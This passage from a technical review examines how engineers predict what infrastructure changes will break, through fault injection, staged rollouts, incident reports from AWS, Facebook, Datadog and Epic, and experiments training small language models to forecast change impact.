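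Bernstein illustrates this with a hypothetical service that has an availability target of 99.995% and actual availability of 99.9999%. Over a 90-day quarter, the target allows about 6.5 minutes of downtime, and real failures would have used eight seconds of it. The engineers could use the other six minutes or so for a planned outage.

This method is cruder than Netflix's, since it has no control group and any harm can reach every user. Its great advantage is that it needs no graph or labelled request, so it can expose dependencies that nobody recorded, including those of background jobs. But the outage has to happen while a program is using the dependency. A job that uses Chubby for ten minutes once a month has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of overlapping a particular six-minute outage. A program that can run for an hour on cached data would also pass the test, even though removing Chubby permanently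 would break it.

### Using successful requests to choose what to break

Netflix's bookmarks test and Google's outages each take down one service at a time, but some failures appear only when two components fail at the same time. Suppose the shop's engineers change Checkout so that it checks the session store for a customer's saved session and calls Login only if the store doesn't respond. Traces of ordinary payments would then contain no calls to Login.

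Peter Alvaro, Joshua Rosen and Joseph Hellerstein proposed a way to find such cases in 2015, lineage-driven fault injection. As MaisonBisson's *Improving automated fault injection* quotes them, their method injects only failures that "could have affected a known good outcome". For the changed shop it would work as follows:

1. The program examines a successful payment, which used Checkout and the session store. Failing either one might have prevented it.
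2. It fails the session store. The payment still succeeds, and the new trace shows Checkout calling Login.
3. It now knows two ways to complete a payment: Checkout with the session store, and Checkout with Login. To stop a payment, a set of faults has to break both:

payment fails if Checkout fails OR (the session store fails AND Login fails)

4. It tests the session store and Login together. It doesn't test Login alone, because the first trace shows a payment that succeeded without it.

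The program has found a hidden dependency and needs to test only three of the seven possible combinations of failures: Checkout alone, the session store alone, and the session store with Login.

Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues adapted the method to Netflix in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (2016). The original prototype replayed the same request with different faults, which was impossible on a live system whose data and software kept changing. The researchers instead grouped requests that used the same set of services and treated each new request in a group as a repeat of the last. They counted an experiment as finding a bug only if more than 75% of the affected requests failed.

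Researchers tested the request that starts the Netflix app and loads the first list of videos. It involves dozens of services, and trying every combination of failures would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. Their method covered the request in under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures, several of which required a combination of faults. The 11 failures are more impressive than the comparison with 2¹⁰⁰, because no engineer would try every combination. A comparison with 200 tests chosen by Netflix's engineers would be fairer, but the researchers don't report one.

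Some of the injected faults also stopped users' devices from reporting errors. The researchers therefore treated missing reports as failures, since the reporting system might have depended on the broken service.

### Tests before release

Developers can also inject faults before customers use the software. *Researching Microservice Resilience* (Meiklejohn, 2021) introduces Filibuster, a tool developed at Carnegie Mellon University that does this. It starts with a company's existing tests, such as one that buys an item and checks the order. According to notes by thesuhas, Filibuster then adds code to every remote call and generates new versions of the test in which those calls fail in different ways.

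The number of versions can grow quickly. Meiklejohn (2023) gives the example of a purchase that makes seven remote calls. If each can succeed or fail, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and a second type of failure would raise the total to 3⁷ = 2,187. Developers can narrow the search with a filter that limits failures to services less critical than their own, since the purchase should survive those failures. If three of the seven calls go to such services, and each can succeed or fail, 2³ = 8 combinations remain.

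These tests can safely include failures that would be too harmful to cause on a live system. But Filibuster can only make a call fail if that call happens during an existing test. If no test runs Billing, its dependencies remain hidden.

*Automated Network-Level Fault Injection Testing of Microservice Architectures*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a method that injects faults into the network between services instead of into the services themselves, so that it can work with a wider range of software.

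There is less agreement on where to run the tests. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a literature review, cites several authors who prefer a separate test environment because of the risk to customers. Others argue that test environments behave too differently from live ones for the results to mean much. The review favours live systems, provided that engineers can control the faults. Both are useful for checking a dependency graph, because engineers can cause more dangerous failures in a test environment, while a live system has the real configuration files, saved copies and forgotten jobs.

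### Drills that test the order of a shutdown

Facebook, now Meta, used live drills to learn in what order it could move traffic between services. *Maelstrom* (2018), by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes software that moves traffic out of a data centre when a storm or a broken cable threatens it. Engineers write a plan for each service as a graph of tasks, with an arrow wherever one task must finish before another starts. Dependents have to move before the services they rely on. Web servers call other services to build each page, so Maelstrom moves users' requests away first and the calls between services second.

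Engineers gave service teams a questionnaire and analysed traces to find the dependencies. They then checked the resulting plan with drills that started small and gradually grew. In one drill, they restored web traffic to a data centre at minute 55, while another service it depended on was still off. Errors rose in proportion to the traffic and continued until an operator restored the other service at minute 375. Nobody had known about that dependency, and the engineers added it to the plan.

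Facebook's first drills took more than ten hours and were interrupted many times as hidden dependencies were discovered. By 2018, the company was running several drills a week and could move all user traffic out of any data centre in under 40 minutes. Better software accounts for some of the improvement, so the figures don't measure the graph's accuracy, but they suggest that a graph becomes much more accurate when people regularly act on it and correct its errors.

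Maelstrom also distinguishes strong dependencies, which affect whether a service works correctly, from weak ones, which affect only its speed or reliability. Operators can ignore weak dependencies in an emergency. The engineers broke some of them in controlled experiments to measure the consequences.

### The case for watching instead of predicting

Experienced teams at Netflix, Google and Facebook kept finding dependencies they hadn't known about, and their systems were always changing. An engineer could reasonably conclude that prediction isn't worth the effort, and that it might be better to make each change on a small part of the system, watch what happens and stop if anything goes wrong. If a faulty release stops all payments for 20 minutes, the shop loses 20 minutes of sales. If the release reaches only 1% of customers and is stopped after the same 20 minutes, the loss is equivalent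 to 12 seconds of sales. Limiting the release in this way works even if the engineers have no idea which services it would break.

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that Microsoft's cloud, Azure, had more than 300 software rollouts a day and was growing too fast for anyone to build an accurate dependency graph at low cost. Specialists could also be wrong about indirect effects. When an update to one service coincided with failures in another, the team responsible for the update said from past experience that the two were unrelated, and the release manager asked to override the warning. The failures returned at the next stage of the rollout, and the team then found that its update was the cause.

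A staged rollout installs a change in several steps, with a pause after each to look for problems. At Azure, a change must first pass through a test environment and two small early environments called canary and pilot. It then goes to a lightly used region, a busier one, and finally the remaining regions in two halves. Azure pairs its regions and puts the two regions of each pair in different halves, so that a bad change doesn't reach both at once.

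Isolated cells limit damage in a similar way. The shop could run 20 cells, each with its own copy of Login, Checkout and Account, its own database and 5% of the customers. A change to one cell would affect at most 5% of customers, as long as the cells are fully separate. If all 20 look up auth.example.com, deleting that record would break every cell.

### How Gandalf detects a bad rollout

With hundreds of rollouts a day, it isn't enough to notice that something has failed, because somebody also has to work out which change to stop. Gandalf, Azure's monitoring system, does this by comparing the times and places of faults and rollouts. It first looks for types of fault that have become far more common than a forecast based on the past 30 days. It then gives each recent rollout a score:

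score = Σ wᵢ · log((Pᵢ − B + 1)/(B + 1))

Pᵢ is the number of faults that appeared on a machine in time window i after the rollout reached it, and B is the number in the 72 hours before. The formula applies only when Pᵢ is greater than B. The four overlapping windows are one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole period since the rollout, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1.

Suppose a new version of Login causes nine faults within an hour, so they count in all four windows. If there were no such faults before the rollout, the score is 15 × log 10, or about 35 using natural logarithms. If there were already four before the rollout, the score is 15 × log 1.2, or about 2.7. If there were none before but the nine faults took two days to appear, they would count only in the last two windows, and the score would be about 7.

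Gandalf also checks whether the faults are concentrated on machines that received the rollout. A separate program, trained on past decisions, then decides whether to stop the rollout based on the number of machines and customers affected. A fast version of the analysis covers the hour after each installation and takes about five minutes to reach a decision, while a slower version covers 30 days.

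Li and colleagues report these results, mainly from 2018:

| | Software on machines that host customers | Services that manage those machines |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| Reported recall | 100% | 99.8% |
| Problems caught | 155 critical failures | 37 |
| Problems missed | No high-impact outages | 2 |

The 100% recall figure means that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so smaller problems may have gone undetected. For the management services, Gandalf raised 39 alerts, two of them false, and missed two real problems. By the usual definition, its recall was therefore 37/39, or 94.9%. The reported 99.8% is close to the share of all 1,200 or so deployments that were not missed problems. That share would be high for almost any detector because most deployments are harmless.

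These are still very good results, and Gandalf stopped 99.2% of the suspicious rollouts of host software before they reached the main production regions. But the results measure how well it detects damage that has already started, which is easier than predicting damage.

### Changes that are hard to contain

A staged rollout works only if the change can be made in parts, the damage appears while someone is watching, and stopping the change limits the damage. Deleting a shared item may meet none of these conditions.

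An engineer has no obvious way to change a global DNS record such as auth.example.com for 1% of Login's copies first, because every copy looks up the same record. A certificate is easier to replace in stages, because the engineer can install the new one on a single server while the others keep the old one.

Damage can appear after the watching period ends. If the shop waits an hour at each of seven stages, it finishes the rollout the same day, perhaps three weeks before Billing runs. Gandalf's 30-day analysis handles some of these cases. For example, it correctly identified a network update that crashed machines one to three days after installation. In another case, a faulty update deleted an important folder without causing any immediate failures. When a customer later installed a different update that used the folder, Gandalf wrongly attributed the resulting failure to the customer's update.

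Some damage also remains after the engineer stops. Reinstalling the previous version of a program doesn't restore customer data that the new version erased. Staging can limit the loss to, say, 1% of the data, but only a backup can restore that 1%. Restoring a DNS record is easier, unless someone else has since claimed the cloud name it pointed to.

Prediction is most valuable for these changes. An engineer who suspects, even from an incomplete graph, that a monthly job uses the record knows to wait for the job to run. Monitoring during the wait can catch dependents that the graph omitted. The case against prediction is persuasive for an ordinary software update that runs on thousands of machines and is easy to reverse, but much weaker for a deletion.

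### Withdrawing a DNS record in steps

The shop can still make the deletion more gradual. The closest published example is Maelstrom, which can reduce a data centre's share of traffic from 100% to zero in five steps of 20%, checking the health of affected services along the way. Some DNS providers can give different answers to a chosen share of queries. However, one resolver may pass its answer to thousands of users, so changing 20% of the answers could affect many more or many fewer than 20% of users.

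It is easier to control the test on the shop's own machines. This is one possible plan:

| Step | What the engineers do | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Point the record at a relay that logs each connection and passes it on, for at least five weeks | Which machines still use the name, probably including Billing's |
| 2 | Shorten how long resolvers keep both the record and negative answers, then wait for old copies to expire | Nothing, but they can undo later steps quickly |
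| 3 | Make the shop's resolver hide the name from one copy of Login, then restart that copy | Whether Login needs the record |
| 4 | Hide it from the test group's copies of Login and compare that group's payments with a control group's | Whether Checkout and Account fail too |
| 5 | Run Billing by hand with the name hidden | Whether Billing needs the record |
| 6 | Remove the public record for a minute, then an hour, then a day | Whether anyone outside the shop complains |
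| 7 | Delete it and keep a copy of its contents | Whether any rarer job needed it |

The restart in step 3 closes open connections and clears saved addresses that could hide the problem. Step 4 is necessary because the other copies of Login would normally take over from the failed one, leaving Checkout and Account unaffected. In this shop, step 3 would fail immediately, and the engineers would have to give Login another way to find what it needs before continuing.

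The plan takes more than a month, which is too long for a record that nobody has used in years. Step 1 alone provides most of the benefit, because it can find Billing without breaking anything.

### Failures that nobody tried

A passed test shows that the system tolerated one failure, of one kind and size, on one occasion. A system with 40 dependencies has 40 possible single failures, 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Lineage-driven fault injection can rule out many of these combinations, but it can use only the services that appear in its traces.

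The size of the failure also matters. When 1% of users lose a service, its fallback receives 1% of the traffic. In a full outage, the fallback would receive a hundred times as much and might fail even if it had passed every small test. Facebook's drills move a whole data centre's traffic, so they cover this better than Netflix's experiments.

Test results also become less reliable as engineers change services and settings, a point made in *Chaos Engineering* (2017), which describes Netflix's methods. Netflix therefore ran Chaos Monkey, which shuts down individual servers, continuously on weekdays, and simulated the loss of a whole region once a month in exercises called Chaos Kong.

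Even a recent test may involve the wrong kind of failure. Basiri and colleagues made calls to one service return errors, and the rest of Netflix's system handled them well. In a later incident, none of that service's servers were listed in the internal directory that other programs use to find them. Netflix's tool could inject only one type of error at each point, so the experiment had not covered this failure.

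## Incident reports: indirect effects that were missed

After a large outage, the company responsible often publishes an account of what failed, in what order and why. Many of these accounts describe an effect that surprised the company's own engineers. A dependency graph can fail to predict such an effect for three reasons:

| Fault in the graph | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| The arrow is missing | Nobody recorded that Billing looks up auth.example.com |
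| The arrow is there, but its strength is wrong | Storefront's need for Checkout has the label "soft", but Storefront hangs when Checkout fails |
| No arrow can express the effect | Checkout retries so often that it overloads a service it calls |

Companies rarely publish the graphs themselves, so anyone sorting real outages this way has to infer the reason from what surprised the engineers.

### The empty DNS record at AWS

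On the night of 19 October 2025, the DNS record for DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region lost all its addresses. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use, so this is the closest real case to deleting auth.example.com. Nobody had decided to delete anything. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the cause was a flaw in the software that keeps the record up to date. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, install the plans in the DNS. The record became empty like this:

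1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, which was true at the time. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor installed one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main record and replaced the new plan with its old one. It didn't repeat the check.
4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just installed. The old plan was now in use, so deleting it removed every address from the record.
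5. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could install another plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

The clean-up deleted the old plan, which had an unexpected dependent. An engineer who had checked the plan's dependents just before step 3 would have found that the main record didn't use it.

The engineers restored the record after about two and a half hours, but the outage continued for another twelve. These are the main events, in Pacific time:

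| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | The record becomes empty, and new connections to DynamoDB fail immediately |
| 11:51 PM | Errors begin in Lambda, which runs customers' code on request, and in some customers' sign-ins |
| 12:38 AM | Engineers identify the DNS as the source |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair tools |
| 2:25 AM | The record is back, and customers reconnect over the next 15 minutes as cached answers expire |
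| 4:14 AM | Engineers start restarting the system that manages EC2's physical servers |
| 5:28 AM | New virtual machines start again, but many soon lack a working network connection |
| 5:30 AM | Some load balancers, which share out traffic among machines, begin to have connection errors |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers stop the load balancers from automatically taking capacity out of service |
| 1:50 PM | EC2 recovers fully |
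| 2:20 PM | The last container services recover, and AWS counts the event as over |

EC2 rents out virtual machines, and those already running kept working throughout. To start a new one on a physical server, EC2's management system must hold a lease on that server, a temporary claim that it maintains every few minutes with a check that uses DynamoDB. While the record was empty, leases gradually ran out, and servers without one couldn't host new virtual machines.

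When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew the leases on a huge number of servers at once. Suppose it can set up 50 leases a second and each attempt times out after five minutes. It can finish a queue of 15,000 attempts in time, but in a queue of 60,000, most attempts time out before their turn, and the system adds new ones to replace them. AWS doesn't give the real figures, but its system stopped making progress in this way. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, so the engineers tried several remedies before limiting new work and restarting the system's machines, which emptied the queues.

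Next, a backlog delayed the network settings for new virtual machines, so EC2 could start the machines but not connect them to the network promptly. The load balancers' health-check system put some of these machines into service before they were connected, so its checks sometimes failed on healthy equipment. The load balancers repeatedly removed that equipment and put it back when the next check passed. This extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic safeguard that took even more capacity out of service.

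This second wave affected services that had already recovered. STS, which issues temporary credentials, was healthy again by 1:19 AM but had new errors from 8:31 to 9:59 AM, starting six hours after the record was restored. A graph search from the record might well have listed STS, but it would not have predicted that STS would fail twice.

AWS's engineers surely knew that EC2's management system used DynamoDB, but an arrow between the two in a dependency graph doesn't show how the effect of a failure depends on its duration. Few leases would have expired during a failure of a few seconds, but after two and a half hours, so many had expired that the system couldn't finish the resulting work.

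Redshift, a data warehouse, failed in every AWS region for customers who used one kind of login, because a defect made it look up their user groups in Northern Virginia. Any dependency graph probably lacked this link, since AWS's regions are supposed to be separate.

During the outage, the Support Center moved to another region as planned but still locked out legitimate customers until 2:40 AM. It was designed to bypass an account-information system if that system's responses were unsuccessful, but the system returned invalid information instead. The dependency, which was soft when the system failed to respond, became hard when the response was wrong.

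### Repair tools that needed the broken network

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began during routine maintenance of its backbone, the private network that connects its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected every data centre. Facebook had a tool for auditing such commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through (Facebook, 2021).

Facebook's DNS servers were in smaller facilities and kept running, but its engineers had programmed each one to withdraw its route from the internet if it couldn't reach the data centres, which normally means the facility has a bad connection. When the whole backbone went down, all the servers withdrew their routes at once, and nobody outside could find Facebook. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes the DNS failure as the first symptom seen from outside, although the fault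 was elsewhere.

The rule was therefore disastrous when it applied to every facility at once, although it was sensible for a single one. The engineers who wrote it knew that the DNS servers checked the backbone, but they misjudged how strong that dependency was. The withdrawal made the backbone a hard dependency of servers that were otherwise still working.

The repair was slow because both the normal and the backup connections to the data centres were down, and many of the internal tools for investigating outages needed DNS. Engineers had to go to the data centres, where strict security delayed them further.

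A graph built from users' requests would leave out these tools, since no user's request passes through them. Adding them reveals a loop: engineers needed the tools to repair the backbone, the tools needed DNS, and DNS needed the backbone. Facebook's report doesn't indicate whether anyone had noticed this loop beforehand. An engineer planning a risky change can look for such a loop by listing everything needed to undo the change and checking whether any of it would fail if the change went wrong.

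Facebook had never run a drill that simulated the loss of its whole backbone, but its regular drills had given engineers practice in restoring traffic gradually. That helped at the end of the outage, when returning all the traffic at once could have overloaded systems from caches to electrical equipment.

### An update that connected separate regions

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, runs its service in five regions on three cloud providers. The regions have no direct connections, so a failure in one shouldn't reach the others. On 8 March 2023, all five failed within the same hour.

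*2023-03-08 Incident* (Lê-Quôc, 2023) describes an incident at Datadog triggered by a security update to part of the Linux operating system. Installing the update restarted a program that manages network settings. When it restarted, the program deleted the routes that Datadog's containers used to communicate, and more than 60% of the company's servers lost their network connections.

Datadog began testing this version of Linux in June 2022 and introduced it to live systems from November, in stages separated by a week to a month. *2023-03-08 incident* (Bernaille, 2023) explains why none of the stages revealed the problem. On a new server, the network program starts before there are any container routes to delete. The harm occurs only if the program restarts later, and Datadog normally replaced servers instead of updating them.

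But Linux's own automatic updates had been switched on for years, and every server installed them between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC. This shared hour linked regions that had no network connection to each other, and Lê-Quôc writes that the engineers were unaware of it.

The graph was missing the arrow from the servers to the automatic update service. Seedat uses this outage to argue for recording which services run on which operating-system image. That would have put the right services on the list of those the update could affect, but every earlier, harmless update would have produced the same list. To predict this failure, an engineer also had to know that the update would restart the network program after the routes were in place, and an arrow between two components doesn't record the order of events.

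Datadog acknowledged in a later review that nearly everything customers used stopped working, even though many servers stayed connected. Lê-Quôc attributes this partly to the fact that some of Datadog's databases work only while a minimum number of their servers can communicate. A hypothetical database that has five servers and needs three has only a 32% chance of surviving if each server has an independent 60% chance of failing. A page that needs three such databases has about a 3% chance of working. To predict this, a graph would need to record the minimum number of servers each database needs.

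The same fault also did different damage on different clouds. AWS automatically replaced the disconnected servers, so websites there came back quickly, but the data on the servers' own disks was lost. Google's and Microsoft's clouds left the servers running, and a restart recovered both the servers and their data. Datadog's engineers at first thought the AWS regions were in better condition, and only later realised they would be harder to repair. Restoring every service took about 27 hours.

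### The alert that stopped working

Renaming a metric causes no outage on the day of the change. A metric is a measurement that a program publishes under a fixed name, such as its number of failed requests. Many companies collect metrics with a program called Prometheus and write alert rules for it. Each rule is a query that Prometheus runs repeatedly, sending an alert if the query returns anything.

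Suppose Checkout publishes a metric called failed_payments, and a rule sends an alert when that number rises. A developer renames the metric to payment_failures but doesn't update the rule. The rule's query now returns nothing, which Prometheus treats as a normal result because the query also returns nothing when there is no problem. The shop finds out weeks later, when payments fail and nobody gets an alert.

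Cloudflare's *Monitoring our monitoring* (2022) reports that the company's monitoring rules broke a few times because a metric they used no longer existed, for example after the company upgraded the program that gathers measurements from its servers. Adding a label to a metric can also break a rule. The risk grows when one rule uses the result of another, because different teams may maintain them. Ordinary tests of the rules don't catch the problem, since they use made-up data in which the old metric still exists.

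Here the arrow from the alert to the metric was missing. Traces of customers' requests won't show it, but it is easy to find in other ways because the alert rule contains the metric's name. Cloudflare's tool pint runs every rule's query against the live system. If a query returns nothing, pint checks whether each metric in it exists, which distinguishes a quiet system from a broken rule. Seedat proposes adding these arrows to the graph by matching names in programs to names in alert rules. Engineers could then see the affected alerts before renaming a metric, while a check of the live system catches the mistake only if someone runs it after the metric has gone.

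### A certificate that expired for 37 minutes

At 12:00 UTC on 6 April 2021, a certificate that hundreds of Epic Games' internal services used to communicate expired, and traffic between them practically stopped. Players couldn't log in or buy games. Engineers found the cause in 12 minutes and had a new certificate at 12:37, which reached the services over the next five to 15 minutes. Full recovery came at 17:35, according to Epic Games' *Expiration Date 4-6-2021*, so more than four-fifths of the incident came after the certificate was working again.

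Preventing the first failure, an expired certificate at Epic, hardly required a dependency graph. Epic's certificate manager could deliver the replacement to hundreds of services within minutes, so the company had a usable record of where the certificate was. But it had no warning of the expiry date, because its monitoring covered whole sections of the DNS and nobody had added this internal one. Automatic renewal was available, but Epic had not yet prioritized switching to it.

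The second failure came from the Epic Games Launcher, the program on players' computers. When it couldn't reach Epic, it kept retrying until it succeeded. Epic had expected the delay between attempts to grow exponentially, but a bug made it grow linearly. A program that waits 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on retries 11 times in an hour, while one that waits 1, 2, 3, 4 seconds and so on retries 84 times. Across millions of computers, the retries raised requests to the Launcher's service to 28 times the normal level and new connections to 3,200 times normal.

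Epic added servers, but each new one immediately reached its connection limit and began losing data. The engineers had to turn most of the traffic away and let it back in slowly. The damage spread from the Launcher to the service it depends on, along the dependency arrow rather than against it. A search for the certificate's dependents would therefore have listed the service but would not have shown the flood of traffic.

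The third failure originated the previous day, when an unrelated change put a faulty version of Epic's online store where new servers would fetch it. The existing servers still had the good version. After the Launcher recovered, the store became busy enough to add servers, which gave customers broken pages. Epic's records showed the same version number everywhere, which misled the engineers for about an hour. The store depended on the stored copy only when it added servers, so a trace from a normal day could not have shown that dependency.

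### Overload that outlasts its cause

Epic's Launcher service and AWS's lease system both stayed overloaded after engineers had fixed the original fault. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of failure metastable. It needs a trigger, which temporarily overloads the system, and a sustaining effect, which keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone.

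In an example from Huang and colleagues, a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Background work cuts its capacity to 600. Requests begin to fail, the programs that sent them try again, and the load doubles to 1,400. The background work then ends and capacity returns to 1,000, but 1,400 requests a second are still arriving, so requests keep failing and causing more retries.

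If retries can at most double the load, the numbers give three cases:

| Original requests per second | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 500 | The service always recovers, because even the doubled load is under 1,000 |
| 500 to 1,000 | The service works until something overloads it, then may stay overloaded |
| Above 1,000 | The service is overloaded from the start |

To recover, the operator in the example has to reduce the original 700 requests to below 500, turning away at least 29% of customers for a time, because restoring the old capacity isn't enough.

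Companies choose to operate in the middle range because it is cheaper. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache of recent answers handles 90% of them. If the cache is lost, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures and found 21, then added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and in over 55% of cases engineers had to reduce the load directly to recover. Engineers' mistakes and existing bugs made up about 45% of the triggers. A 2013 failure at Spotify began when an unexpected dependency caused a surge in load, and it lasted more than eight hours. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade were metastable. Some reports were unclear about whether a sustaining effect was present, so the researchers had to use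 their judgement.

No arrow in the graph can express this effect, because the outcome depends on the load at the time. If the shop's engineers make a mistake at 3 AM, when Login gets 400 requests a second, Login may recover as soon as they undo it. At noon, when it gets 700, the same mistake could stop Login for hours, even though the graph is the same. Predicting the outcome requires knowing each service's load, capacity and retry rules. Fault injection can reveal some of the loops involved. In *CSnake*, Qian, Tan and Zhang (2026) look for self-sustaining failures by linking the results of separate injected faults.

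### Two working systems that misunderstand each other

AWS's Support Center received an answer, but it was wrong. In a related problem, two systems each work as designed but fail together because they interpret a message differently. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari et al., 2023) calls this a cross-system interaction failure and counts how often it occurs.

A missed indirect effect caused the December 2020 outage of Google's identity service. A monitor that was no longer registered reported the service's usage as 0, so the quota system calculated that the service needed almost no capacity and reduced its allowance.

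A second example involves Flink, which processes data, and YARN, which supplies its computing capacity. Flink repeated any unanswered request every half second, adding it to the earlier ones. When YARN took longer than that to respond, the requests grew into the thousands and overloaded YARN.

Tang and colleagues examined 55 incident reports, made up of all 15 of AWS's summaries of major events and 20 recent reports each from Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Eleven of the 55 incidents (20%) were failures of this kind. They lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also harmed other services.

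Public reports contain few technical details, so the researchers also studied bug reports from seven widely used open-source systems. They read a random sample of 360 from the 1,428 serious problems that mentioned more than one of the systems. They found 120 cross-system interaction failures and only 26 ordinary dependency failures, in which one system stopped working and the other failed to handle the outage. By this count, 82% of the failures between systems happened while the dependency was available.

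That figure points to a limit of hard and soft labels, which record what happens when a dependency is lost. Fault injection has a similar limit, because the usual experiment makes a service slow or unavailable. The figure comes from bug reports rather than outages, and the proportion may be different inside a company, where one group of engineers can control both sides of a connection. But in these cases the graph had the correct edge, and knowing its strength would not have helped.

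Testing pairs of systems together can find some of the disagreements in advance. The researchers tested Spark with Hive, which often share data, and found 15 new disagreements. Developers had acknowledged nine of them by the time the paper appeared.

### What incident reports can't measure

These cases don't show that predictions usually miss something important, because companies write incident reports only about failures. AWS, for example, promises a public summary only after an event with broad and significant impact. If engineers correctly predict that a deletion would break Checkout and cancel the deletion, there is no outage and no report. There is also no report if they cancel a harmless change because they wrongly predicted damage.

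Precision and recall can't be calculated from published incident reports. Suppose two companies each make 10,000 changes a year and publish three incident reports. Their reports could look exactly alike even if one company correctly predicted the effects of the remaining 9,997 changes and the other made no predictions and was lucky.

The companies also choose what to include in their reports. They have customers to reassure and sometimes compensation to pay, so they could easily leave out an embarrassing warning that someone ignored. Only four of the 11 reports on cross-system failures in Tang and colleagues' sample mentioned a change to the code involved.

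Accounts of the same incident can differ even on basic facts. According to Amazon's status updates for the October 2025 outage, engineers had traced the fault to DNS by 12:26 AM and all services were back to normal by 3:01 PM. In its detailed summary, Amazon puts these times at 12:38 AM and 2:20 PM, but adds that some Redshift customers' systems were unavailable until 4:05 AM the next day, so the length of the outage depends on whose recovery counts as the end.

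The missed dependencies look more obvious in hindsight than they were. Datadog's engineers could trace a single path from a 2020 change in Linux to the lost routes after the outage, but before it, that path was one of a vast number of possible interactions among thousands of components, nearly all of them harmless.

A company could measure how accurately it predicts blast radius by listing the components it expects each change to harm, then comparing the list with what happens. It would have to do this for uneventful changes as well as those that cause incidents. None of these companies' reports contains such a record.

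## Experiments: AI models predicting what a change will break

To make the record that companies don't publish, researchers can build systems they are free to damage, predict what each change will break, make the change and note every failure. Su and colleagues, whose formal limit on graph-based predictions was discussed earlier, did this to train AI language models. Their paper is a preprint from October 2026. Four of its six authors list an affiliation with the company CausalDynamics.com, and nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the experiments yet.

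### The task

A coding agent typically edits one program and runs that program's tests. Suppose an agent renames a field in Login's replies and updates Login's tests to match. The tests pass, but Checkout still reads the field by its old name and fails.

The model has to name every component that a change will break before anyone runs the change. It receives a description of the change and the recorded dependencies around it, but not the other components' code. Su and colleagues used two main kinds of test system:

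- **Synthetic systems.** These are the generated systems described earlier, each with four to seven services, a shared library and usually some databases and event streams. Under the researchers' rules, a failure spreads one step further with probability 0.4.
- **Real libraries.** These are open-source libraries and the packages that use them, such as the Python library Marshmallow with four of its dependents. A dependent counts as broken if its own tests fail after the library changes.

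The synthetic tests measure how well a model can learn the researchers' rules, while the real-library tests involve software that people use. Neither includes a deleted DNS record or an expired certificate.

### Several changes from one starting point

The training data come from a repeated procedure:

1. The software restores a saved copy of a system and checks that it is healthy.
2. An "explorer" proposes several alternative changes, such as the one it prefers, a risky one and one that is subtly wrong.
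3. The software makes one of the changes and records what breaks.
4. It restores the saved copy and tries the next change.

Restoring the copy makes the comparison fair. If the shop's engineers deleted the DNS record on Monday and replaced it with an alias on Tuesday, a new release of Checkout between the two changes could explain why only the deletion did damage.

Each trial takes time, so the explorer favours components where earlier results contradicted reachability. In the real libraries, 24.4% of the changes it chose this way caused damage that reachability missed, compared with 15.7% of randomly chosen changes. Both figures count only changes that passed the library's own tests. But the extra discoveries barely improved the trained model. Its F1 on hidden dependencies rose from 0.142 to 0.145 after it trained on the targeted changes, and to 0.161 after it trained on the random ones.

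In the synthetic systems, targeting seemed more useful when there were few trials. With 100 recorded changes, a related method produced an F1 of 0.529, compared with 0.399 for random selection. With 360 changes, agents trained on random changes did slightly better.

### What the model learns from

The model reads up to 30 arrows from the part of the graph within two steps of the change, written out as text. It first learns the answer format from examples. It then makes repeated attempts, and a program rewards each one by comparing it with the recorded damage:

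reward = 0.2 × (score for correct format) + F1

A model has to infer any arrow that is missing from the graph, and in the synthetic systems every omitted arrow leaves a clue. For instance, the graph may omit a service's call to Login but still record that the service has a setting containing Login's address. The model can learn how often such a clue indicates a real dependency. This method could find Billing's missing dependency if Billing's configuration file contained auth.example.com. If Billing assembled that name while running, there might be no clue, so missing dependencies are easier to infer in the synthetic tests than in some real systems.

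Giving the model more information can also make its predictions worse. When the researchers added arrows for calls seen only in running systems, F1 fell to 0.469 because the extra arrows took up some of the 30 available places. Raising the limit to 60 increased F1 to 0.592.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The F1 scores come from different groups of changes and shouldn't be averaged:

| Changes tested | Reachability | Trained model |
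|---|---|---|
| 90 changes to new synthetic systems | 0.431 | 0.571 |
| Synthetic changes with damage through hidden dependencies | 0.189 | 0.304 |
| 137 real-library changes with damage the graph missed | 0.137 | 0.198 |

The score of 0.571 is the average of three training runs (0.537, 0.565 and 0.611). The model had 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards.

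The real-library score is low. For comparison, a model would have an F1 of 0.2 if it found one in five failures and one in five of its predicted failures were correct. Almost all of the gain over reachability came from a description of how each dependent used the changed function. Without it, the model scored 0.142, practically the same as reachability. This fits the theoretical result that predictions improve when they use information from outside the graph.

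F1 over all 984 real-library changes is not very informative. So many of the changes were harmless that always answering "nothing will break" also scored well.

Reachability predicted damage along recorded dependencies better than the trained model did. In the real libraries, it scored 0.675, while the trained model with the extra usage information scored 0.575. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.689.

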